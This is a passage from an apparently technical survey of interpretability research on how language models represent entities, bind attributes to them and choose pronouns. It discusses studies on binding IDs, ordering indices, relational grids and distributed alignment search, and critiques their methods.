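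LDA uses the entity labels, so a fair test needs data that wasn't used to fit it. The appendix describes an 80/20 split between training and test data for the linear probes that the researchers also trained, but mentions no split for LDA or the centroids. The clustering scores may therefore come from the same states used to fit the projection. The probes, which reached an F1 of around 0.9, may have the same problem if LDA was applied before the split.

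The random baseline doesn't settle this, because the researchers generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions. They never passed 4,096-dimensional noise through LDA.

Overfitting probably has little effect on the dataset as a whole, because there are about 40 states for every dimension. If all the states were noise, a standard result in random matrix theory suggests that differences between entities would account for roughly 5 percent of the variance along a typical direction and 14 percent along the best direction LDA could find. Even with 20 directions as good as the best one, a classifier choosing among 7,877 centroids would be wrong nearly every time, so overfitting can't explain an F1 of 0.91. It could have more influence on the scores for ambiguous names, where the classifier chooses among only a few entities.

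### Entity or topic

Even if mentions of the two Georgias separated cleanly, topic could explain the split. Texts about the country mention Tbilisi and the Caucasus, and texts about the American state mention Atlanta, so the mentions could separate even if the model does nothing to identify which Georgia is meant.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, give reason to take this seriously. They split the state at position t of text c into four parts:

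h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all states, pos(t) is what states at position t share across texts, ctx(c) is what states in text c share, and resid(c, t) is the rest. The ctx vectors clustered clearly by document and topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters.

Two women in the same story have the same ctx, so ctx can't distinguish Mary from her sister. Any information that does must be in resid, or in pos if the women always appear in the same places. A stricter version of the test on names would compare entities that appear in the same documents, or subtract each document's average state before computing the centroids.

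Sakata and colleagues also tested whether models can use these states. They gave Llama-2 13B prompts of the form "Does X refer to A or B?" and replaced the state at X with the state from a mention of one of the two entities. The wrong option was the entity whose states were most similar to the correct one's, such as Nissan for Tesla. The model chose correctly up to about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The states therefore contain usable information, but encoding the word itself would often be enough for this task. For example, a state that encoded only "Diego" could distinguish San Diego from San Francisco. Accuracy also correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well an entity's states were separated.

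### One neuron for several names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the name of each of 200 well-known entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven models they tested, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 percent of the entities. Topic is a less likely explanation for this finding, because the prompts were short and supplied hardly any context, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".

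The neuron found for "Barack Obama" was also the top one for most misspellings and variants of the name. Tests with acronyms for the FBI and with names for Paris in several languages gave similar results. If different names activate the same neuron, it adds the same vector to the residual stream each time. This would make the mentions' states more similar, which fits the early peak in the clustering results.

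Interventions support this for Qwen2.5-7B. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at almost 1.0. The loss was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. They also replaced the name in a question with "X", set the state at that position to the average for all entities, and activated the missing entity's neuron. A correct answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63 percent of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 2 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably raised the success rate. The evidence from the other six models was weaker.

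These neurons provide access to facts the model learned in training. The model has no such facts about the Mary who phoned her sister, so it has only the text to distinguish her from other people. Results for famous names may not apply to her.

### Clusters without labels

Nearest-centroid assignment is also one step of k-means, a common clustering method. K-means starts with k provisional centroids, assigns each state to the nearest, recalculates the centroids, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Sakata and colleagues instead calculated their centroids from the correct labels and assigned the states only once. Their results show that entities are fairly easy to separate when the labels are available, but not that k-means, which uses no labels, would group states by entity rather than by topic or part of speech.

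K-means and related methods also require a choice of k. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, and stopped at 1,000 clusters so that few would be very large or very small. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces this with a learned codebook that needs fewer computing resources on large datasets, but its size is still fixed in advance.

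HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It finds dense regions of points separated by sparse ones, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of density thresholds. Points in sparse regions stay unclustered. In 2026, researchers applied it to the states of GPT-2 Large, one text at a time, and about half of the tokens fell into clusters, which could be as small as two tokens. A copy of the model with random weights had a similar share of clustered tokens, in fewer and tighter clusters, so clusters alone aren't evidence that a model has learned anything about entities.

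Such clusters may well be based on word form. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared clusters from seven models with human-defined categories. Clusters in the lower layers mostly matched features of the words themselves, such as affixes, while grammatical categories were better represented in the middle and higher layers. If the same is true within a single text, every "she" might end up in one cluster, whoever it refers to.

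Position could also explain the clustering, at least in GPT-2. Song and Zhong found that the size of the positional component relative to the centred states was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama-2, on the same kind of web text. Tokens in GPT-2 could therefore cluster because they are near each other in the text, and a result from GPT-2 may not hold for newer models.

Researchers could use the adjusted Rand index to tell these explanations apart. It measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, with a score of about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. They could compare HDBSCAN's clusters with groupings of the tokens by entity, by word and by position, and see which matches best. The entity comparison would have to leave out repeated words, since two occurrences of "Mary" usually share both an entity and a spelling.

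### Would a pronoun join the cluster?

Even if mentions of named entities cluster, pronouns may not join those clusters. Sakata and colleagues didn't test any mentions that, like "she", must get their referent from an antecedent. Pronouns are also extreme cases of both ambiguity and variability. "She" can refer to any woman, and its variability with "Mary" is 1, the maximum, because the two words share no letters in matching positions. The models' scores already fell sharply when variability was above 0.8.

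Repetition may matter much more for names than for pronouns. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) measured how much each earlier word contributed to a model's prediction of the next one. For names, the most important word was often an earlier mention of the same entity, mainly because texts repeat names word for word. For pronouns, picking the most important word identified the antecedent less often than simply picking the most recent pronoun did.

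One published example seems to show an anaphor taking on a name, but the name could instead come from the sentence in the model's input. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out the name a state represents. In one version of their test, the model's input also included the original sentence. With "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the state at "latter" in the model Phi-2 correctly produced "Mandelbrot". It did so even before the first layer, when that state contains only the word "latter", and the state at the comma also produced "Mandelbrot" at that point.

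Context made a large difference even for names. Phi-2 reproduced 93 percent of names exactly from the state at their last token when the sentence was available, but only 64 percent without it. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's state often doesn't contain the whole name. The centroid of a person's name mentions may therefore not fully represent the person, another reason to test pronouns directly.

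A direct test needs texts in which the words before the pronoun settle who it refers to. It also needs to prevent word order from giving the answer away. Lepori and McCoy did this by switching between "himself" and "him", but then the pronoun itself changes. Four versions of one short text avoid that:

| Text | Referent of "she" |
|---|---|
| Mary stayed at home and Ruth went to work. At home, she | Mary |
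| Mary stayed at home and Ruth went to work. At work, she | Ruth |
| Ruth stayed at home and Mary went to work. At home, she | Ruth |
| Ruth stayed at home and Mary went to work. At work, she | Mary |

Across the four versions, neither the order of the names nor the final phrase predicts which woman "she" refers to. Longer versions would mention each woman by name several times before the pronoun. For each layer, researchers would average the states at each woman's name mentions to get her centroid, then check whether the state at "she" is closer to the right woman's centroid. They would leave the pronoun out of both centroids because, in high dimensions, even a random vector tends to be closer to an average that includes it. With the pronoun left out, random vectors would be right half the time. Before comparing distances, the researchers would subtract the average difference between pronouns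 and names, which has nothing to do with the referent. Any projection would have to be learned from other stories with other names.

If the state at "she" were closer to the correct centroid well over half the time, it would at least weakly belong to the cluster. To check that this didn't depend on the spelling of the names, the researchers could refer to the women by descriptions such as "the nurse" in some mentions. A result near 50 percent would be harder to interpret, because the state at "she" could encode Mary's identity in directions that the states at her name don't use.

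## How models index entities and their attributes

A model could connect a pronoun with its referent by giving each entity an index when the text introduces it, copying the index to later mentions, and matching indices whenever it needs a fact about that entity. The state at "she" could then identify Mary through this index, even if it were no closer to the state at "Mary" than to the state at "sister".

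Most of the evidence for such indices concerns binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. In "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", the model has to bind Alice to Paris and Bob to Tokyo.

### Swapping the indices

Suppose that each state is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the index:

state at "Alice" = v(Alice) + e₁

state at "Paris" = v(Paris) + a₁

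state at "Bob" = v(Bob) + e₂

state at "Tokyo" = v(Tokyo) + a₂

If the text continues with "Alice is in", the model can retrieve e₁ from "Alice", and a head can then attend to whichever city has a₁. This works as long as the head's W_Q maps e₁ and its W_K maps a₁ to vectors that point in similar directions. The states at "Alice" and "Paris" needn't be similar overall. Even if e₁ and a₁ were the same vector, with length 1, and the word vectors had length 10, the cosine between the two states would be only about 0.01, assuming all the other parts are orthogonal.

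Now take a₁ out of the state at "Paris" and put in a₂, and do the reverse at "Tokyo". The words and their order stay the same, but Alice's index now matches Tokyo's. Swapping the indices of the names has the same effect, and swapping both pairs restores the original matches:

| Swap | Alice | Paris | Bob | Tokyo | Where is Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Paris |
| Cities only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Tokyo |
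| Names only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Tokyo |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Paris |

The last row tests whether the swaps worked only by damaging the states. If they did, two swaps would do more damage than one.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) performed these swaps on LLaMA 30B and called the indices binding IDs. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name each person's city.

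A swap requires only the difference between the two indices. To estimate it, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the states at the second country and the first over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They did the same for the names. This table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fitted the original text:

| Swap | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
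|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

After a swap, the model almost always gave the other person's city, so accuracy was close to 0. If the swap had only erased the binding, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or more.

The indices aren't simply positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the tokens' position encodings so that the two names seemed to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for attributes that come later.

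The indices also transferred partly between tasks. In a version with three people, removing the index differences reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the task's own differences raised it to 88 percent. Differences taken from a task with coloured shapes raised it to 71 percent, and those from a task with biographies to only 47 percent. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism.

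Matching indices requires a head whose queries and keys bring out the index and ignore most of the rest. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find the relevant directions. For each query q, they collect keys k that share a feature with it and keys that don't, while keeping other features constant. They then calculate

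ΔC = average of q kᵀ (feature matches) − average of q kᵀ (feature differs)

Factorising ΔC gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys. In a small attention head trained on an artificial task with two known features, swapping both features between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. Lee and colleagues also used the method to identify low-dimensional subspaces for binding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. However, the method finds only features that researchers define in advance, which may not be the units the model uses.

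### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that binding IDs mostly reflect order of mention, unlike Heim's card numbers, which only have to differ from each other. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, and they applied PCA to the states at the box's letter in that sentence. In layer 8, the first component arranged the boxes in the order the text had introduced them. Dai and colleagues call this information an ordering ID.

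A PCA plot alone would be weak evidence, so they also moved the state at "Z" along the component. One step changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", the second object. Further steps produced "map" twice, then "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the fourth object, a coat. The index behaves like a position on a scale, where a fixed-size step can stay within one object's range or skip the next one.

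Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list to separate order of mention from position in the text. The component correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with filler length. When they wrote texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without placing any object in a box, the component still ordered them in nearly the same way. So the component primarily encodes order, whether or not there is anything to bind, and the model can use matching places in the order to retrieve an attribute. The study examined only states in the final sentence, so it doesn't explain how the indices got there.

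### Position, word and pointer

If neighbouring indices are similar, a model should confuse neighbours in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found this confusion, along with two other mechanisms that compensate for it. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of statements such as "Ann loves ale".

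The positional mechanism retrieves an answer by its group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism retrieves the answer paired with the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token and is unrelated to reflexive pronouns such as "herself".

All three normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts that separate them. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the state at the last token of the second text and put it into the first:

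| Mechanism | What the transplanted state would carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the transplanted state might have contained the answer itself. To check this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The model didn't answer "cod", which suggests that the state contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they transplanted the state from one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by that layer it had retrieved the word itself.

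With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the right position. Two other mechanisms took over, with the lexical mechanism stronger when the answer came last in its group and the reflexive mechanism stronger when it came first. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle of its group. The causal mask explains this difference. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so when the question is who loves tea, a head can't find Tim by matching "tea" to that state.

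The researchers then fitted a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

P, L and R are the index numbers of the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ varies with P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The position term therefore also raises the scores of groups near P, while the word and pointer terms each raise the score of a single group.

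For Gemma 2 2B, they carried out 150 transplants for each combination of P, L and R and averaged the resulting probabilities. With 20 groups, this gave 8,000 distributions, of which they used 70 percent for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The table shows the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
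|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, always exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 0.95 for the full mixture and 0.44 for exact position alone. This makes the positional account look worse than it is, because the exact-position formula gives every other group a probability of zero and does slightly worse than one that treats all groups equally. The version with a bell curve is a fairer comparison, and it does much better, though still clearly worse than the mixture.

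The lexical mechanism weakened as the researchers added filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. This could be a problem for pronouns in long texts. "She" doesn't repeat the name that the lexical mechanism uses, so a model would probably have to rely more on position or on a pointer.

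### A grid of entities and relations

In a list of who loves what, each entity has one attribute. But a person in a story may have a birthplace, a home, a favourite city and a city they dislike, so an index for the person isn't enough to find the right city. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that models combine an index for the entity with an index for the relation.

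The experiments tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on stories about five topics, with 1,000 stories per topic. Each story had three entities with four attributes each, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the stories to sound more natural. Each attribute was labeled with two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation. If Brad is the first entity in the story and current home is the second relation, the city where he lives is labeled (1, 2), and the city where the second entity lives is labeled (2, 2).

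The researchers used PLS to predict both labels from the state at each attribute in layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers. Two to five components were enough for a near-perfect fit, and layers 10 to 20 gave the best results. Because PLS is prone to overfitting, the researchers also fitted the models to random labels as a check. If the fit used all 12,000 attributes for a topic, overfitting can't explain the result, because random labels would give an average R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.34 even with all 4,096 dimensions, and less with five components.

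On a plot of the first two components, the attributes form a rough grid. One direction separates the entities and the other separates the relations. Dai and colleagues call each position on the grid a cell.

They also replaced the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 with uneven sequences such as 1, 5, 30 and 100, which PLS predicted almost as well. They conclude that the states encode order rather than exact numbers. But all of their sequences increased. If PLS could predict a scrambled sequence such as 3, 1, 4, 2 equally well, the states might distinguish the cells without ordering them.

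### Moving attributes across the grid

Because PLS uses the labels, the grid needs a causal test. Dai and colleagues used questions of the form "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the right answer is Berlin. The question doesn't mention living anywhere, so the model can't find the answer by matching the wording.

They then sampled 10,000 points across the plane of the grid and moved the state at an attribute towards each of them:

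h_new = h + α Wᵀ (p − W h)

Here h is the original state, p is the target point, W projects states onto the plane, and α sets the strength. If α is 1 and the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, the state's projection lands exactly on p and its components perpendicular to the plane stay the same. The researchers repeated this for the attributes in 50 random samples and recorded the model's score for the attribute each time. The score was highest when the state was in its own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. Mapping the scores over the whole plane again produced a grid.

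The researchers also changed the indices in the question. When they shifted the relation index at the example answer, or the entity index at the name, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. They propose that the example supplies the relation, the name supplies the entity, and the last token combines the two into a cell.

As a control, they perturbed the attribute states either within the grid's subspace or within a random subspace. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation within the grid's subspace grew, while perturbing the random subspace had little or no effect. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a few random directions out of 4,096 will mostly miss anything the model uses. The smooth pattern in the sweep is better evidence, since general damage wouldn't make each attribute score highest in its own cell.

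### Is the grid merely positional?

If a story always gives a person's birthplace before their home, the relation index might only reflect how many attributes have already appeared. Dai and colleagues tested this in several ways.

They first shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, leaving the first entity's in the usual order, and removed some attributes. The grid kept its general shape, and a projection learned from the altered stories predicted the labels in the original stories with an R² of about 0.8. In 13 further patterns, some with different relations missing for different entities, the R² was around 0.95. These results suggest that the index depends on when the text first introduces a relation, not just on the attribute's place in the current list.

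The relation index also seems to contain some of the relation's meaning. In one set of texts, a man works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The projected states at the two jobs he has were similar, and so were those at the two he dislikes. When the researchers changed which relations had similar meanings, the pattern of similarity changed accordingly, even though each person still had four attributes in a row. An index that encoded only position or an arbitrary number wouldn't change this way.

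The grid also varies with topic. A projection learned from stories about cities didn't always work for stories about jobs. The fit improved after the researchers added a translation vector, and they concluded that the grids have a consistent structure. However, their formula calculates a separate vector for each cell from the average difference between topics in that cell. This aligns the cell averages whether or not the grids share a structure, so the better fit is weak evidence that they do.

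### Why networks develop indices

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* examines where such indices come from. The researchers trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". After training, they switched the indices and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network then gave the other attribute.

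The flip rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 percent with larger vocabularies. It was also 100 percent when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but fell to 44 percent when each token had only one role during training. Varied data presumably makes shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful, so the network has to learn something more abstract.

A network without attention, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached a flip rate of 100 percent, so attention was not necessary. On a related task with abstract rules, networks with small vocabularies first learned a shortcut and developed abstract representations only after much more training. All of these networks were small and received only artificial sequences, so the results don't show how a large language model learns to index people in ordinary text.

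### No running record of changes

Models don't seem to overwrite an entity's old attributes with new ones, as a reader could cross out "Paris" on Alice's file card and write "Oslo" after learning that she has moved. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that put objects in seven boxes and then added, removed or moved some of them. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the".

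If a model updated its record as it read, the state at the last token might contain the current contents of every box. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama 13B. Probes that predicted which box an object was in stayed below 30 percent accuracy for objects the text had mentioned (chance was about 12 percent). Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90 percent (chance was 50 percent). The scores aren't directly comparable, because the first task has eight possible answers and the second has two, but the difference is large.

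Tang and colleagues also looked for a complete record spread across earlier tokens, but they couldn't decode the updated contents of a box at the phrases that described each change. The model didn't work through the changes one layer at a time, because the earlier and final contents of the box appeared at around the same depth. Otherwise, the earlier contents would have been easiest to decode in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. The model seems to collect the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question.

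When an object was added to a box, the model used the same order subspace as it did for the initial contents. When an object was removed, the model attached a tag to it that made the model less likely to name that object at all. Because the tag isn't specific to one box, the researchers could predict errors, which they then confirmed.

So if "she" refers to Alice, the state at that word may contain an index for her without her current location, which the model can look up later. This result may not hold for every kind of text, though. Tang and colleagues suspect that updating a record helps models little when the text names each object explicitly, and texts with pronouns name objects explicitly less often.

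### Position and role in a scene

Most of these indices depend on order of mention, but Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, found one that reflects a fact about the referent itself. Their experiment on the positions of coloured shapes is the one Paperno relates to Frege's distinction. They gave the three models the scene either as an image or as a written description, and also gave the description to the text-only models from which the three had been built.

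The position component was calculated from the state at an object's mention in the question. Subtracting the average state for all objects of the same kind, such as red circles, and then averaging the remainders for each location left mainly the location. In the written descriptions, an object's location was the place implied by the text, not its order of mention.

They then added the difference between two locations to the states at both mentions, as if the objects had traded places. The table shows how often this reversed the model's judgement, at the layer where it worked best:

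| Input | LLaVA (%) | InternVL (%) | Pixtral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Written description | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Written description, text-only model | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Paperno's range of 75–94 percent thus applies only to images. Random directions of the same length had much weaker effects in all three conditions.

The second component concerns an object's role in the question. In "Is the circle left or right of the star?", the model has to locate the circle, and the star is the landmark. Song and colleagues compared the states at the same object in both roles within the same scene. Some questions began with the object to locate and others with the landmark, so order of mention couldn't explain the difference. The differences pointed in a consistent direction. Pushing both objects' states towards the opposite role lowered the correct answer's score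 more than pushing them in random directions did.

Strengthening the role component improved the models' consistency on real photographs. Given written descriptions of the scenes, Pixtral answered both a question and its reversed version correctly 65.7 percent of the time, up from 57.8 percent. But swapping either the locations or the roles reverses the correct answer, so we can't tell from a changed answer which component changed. Separating the two components depends on how the researchers estimated the directions. A stricter test would change the role component and check that the location can still be decoded.

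The researchers replaced the states at the objects in a written description with states from a scene where the objects had traded places. This changed the location information at the later mentions in the question and reversed 10 to 24 percent of the answers, on average across layers. The words "the red circle" don't indicate where the circle is, so the later mention must have gotten its location from the earlier text.

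An entity can also have different attributes in different contexts. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Both colours belong to the same cup, so an entity index alone wouldn't be enough to choose between them. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace of at most four dimensions determined which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on one type of context, such as a belief, also worked for others, such as the past. On the paper's transfer index, three models scored between 0.71 and 0.89, well above random subspaces.

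### Names, repeated nouns and pronouns

Nearly all of this evidence comes from texts that repeat a name or noun. The questions in Feng and Steinhardt's main task repeat a person's name, and those in *Mixing Mechanisms* repeat a name or an object. The box experiments repeat the box's label, the small trained networks receive the same token twice, and the studies of scenes and paintings repeat nouns such as "circle" and "cup". Repetition makes indexing easier because a head can find the earlier mention by matching the word and then copy its index. A pronoun such as "she" doesn't match the earlier word, so the model has to determine the referent another way before it can copy the right index.

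The exception is the 2026 study by Dai and colleagues. One of its stories says where Brad was born and where he lives, then continues with "He has a fondness for London". "London" belongs in one of Brad's cells, although only "he" connects it with him. The accurate predictions of entity indices in these stories therefore suggest that the model uses pronouns. But in the published stories about cities, "he" refers to the man introduced most recently, so an index for the latest new name would work just as well. In a story about families, "he" refers to Eric even though the text has named his wife and son since then, but an index for the person the current passage is about would still be enough. The researchers also measured the state at "London", not at "he", so a head at "London" could have taken the index directly from "Brad" without using the pronoun's state.

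In another test, the researchers used descriptions as anaphors. A nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and the text then gives the gender of "the person living in Singapore" and "the person living in Canada". The researchers predicted the right person's index from the state at "female" with 94 to 95 percent accuracy, whether or not the gender fitted the stereotype. This test comes closer to anaphor resolution, since the model has to connect the second description with the CEO. But in the published example, the descriptions come in the same order as the people, so order of mention would also give the right index. Texts with the descriptions in reverse order would rule this out.

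## Which directions decide the pronoun a model chooses

Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they", then mentions a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. If it relies on the link between the technician and "they", it will choose correctly. But it could also repeat the latest pronoun, "she", or choose "he" because it associates technicians with men. The state from which it answers may contain information about all three pronouns. To learn which information decides the answer, researchers have to find the relevant parts of the state and change them.

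*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by training.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it turns them into two hidden numbers:

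h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

One hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. We can test this with a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1). If we copy the record of x₁ from the source into the base, the answer should change to "true". Copying h₁ doesn't change the answer, because the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. But h₁ and h₂ are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The hypothesis was right, but the network stores the inputs along axes that are rotated relative to h₁ and h₂.

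In a language model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS has to learn it. As in activation patching, researchers record the states for a base text and a source text at one layer and position, but they replace the base state with a mixture of the two:

h_new = Rᵀ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

where R is the rotation, Rᵀ undoes it, and ∘ multiplies two vectors number by number. The mask m is 1 for the rotated coordinates that come from the source and 0 for the rest. The base run continues from h_new, and the researchers compare its output with what the hypothesis predicts after the same swap. Training adjusts R to make the two agree more often, but leaves the model itself unchanged.

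Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which they agree:

IIA = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps

A swap can count as correct even if the resulting answer is wrong for the base text, because the hypothesis may predict an error.

In the original method, researchers choose how many coordinates to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made this number learnable in a version called Boundless DAS. The mask value for coordinate i is

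m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁) / β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i) / β)

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and b₁ and b₂ are boundaries that training can move. When β is large, the swap mixes the source and the base in many coordinates, so small changes to the boundaries have gradual effects. As β shrinks towards 0, the mask becomes 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them. When Wu and colleagues used the method to study how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, checks whether a price is within a range, each successful variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

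### The technician and the customer

Katharina Trinley and three colleagues used Boundless DAS to study pronoun choice in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (June 2026). In one of their examples, the technician ("they") has been having a bad day and the customer ("she") has slept well. The model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". They tested three hypotheses about what determines its choice:

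| Hypothesis | The model chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The pronoun the text has used for the technician | they |
| Recency | The latest pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun it associates with technicians | he |

The researchers had the model answer a multiple-choice question with the options "he", "she" and "they", and changed its state at the answer position. As with the circuit for plural reference, the experiment therefore tests how the model chooses a pronoun, not what the state at an existing pronoun contains.

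The ten models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B). People make almost no errors on this task, but adding one sentence about another person can make the models choose the wrong pronoun. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 90.4 percent of the time without that sentence and 48.8 percent with it. Qwen2.5 72B did best, with its accuracy falling from 93.2 to 82.0 percent. These are all older models, so current ones may make fewer of these errors.

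The researchers trained DAS on the six models with up to 13 billion parameters. They built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 items each, in which two hypotheses agree about the source text and the third differs. In the set that isolates the stereotype, for example, the source calls the technician "she", which fits both binding and recency. The table shows the IIA for each hypothesis on the set that isolates it:

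| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Most of these scores are well above one in three, so the swaps usually had the predicted effect. But the other hypotheses often scored just as well on the same set. On the set that isolates binding, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.93 for binding, 0.95 for recency and 1.00 for stereotype.

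That perfect score for stereotype is weak evidence that the swap carried information about the occupation. The researchers determined each model's stereotypes by having it fill the gap without any context, and Qwen2.5 7B chose "he" for nearly all of the 60 occupations. A swap that only pushed the model towards "he" would therefore score almost perfectly. OLMo 2 1B chose "he" for every occupation, and OLMo 2 7B chose "she" for nearly all of them, including engineers and firefighters. For these models, "default pronoun" would be a more accurate term than "stereotype".

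Another problem is that the source text in the published examples mentions only the technician, so its one pronoun is both the bound pronoun and the latest one. In the example that isolates binding, that pronoun is "she", but the recency prediction is "he", the latest pronoun in the base text. If the scoring followed these examples, a swap could count as a success for recency even if the model was still following the base text's latest pronoun. The occupation is also the same in both texts, so copying the stereotype from one to the other should change nothing.

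### Two subspaces or three

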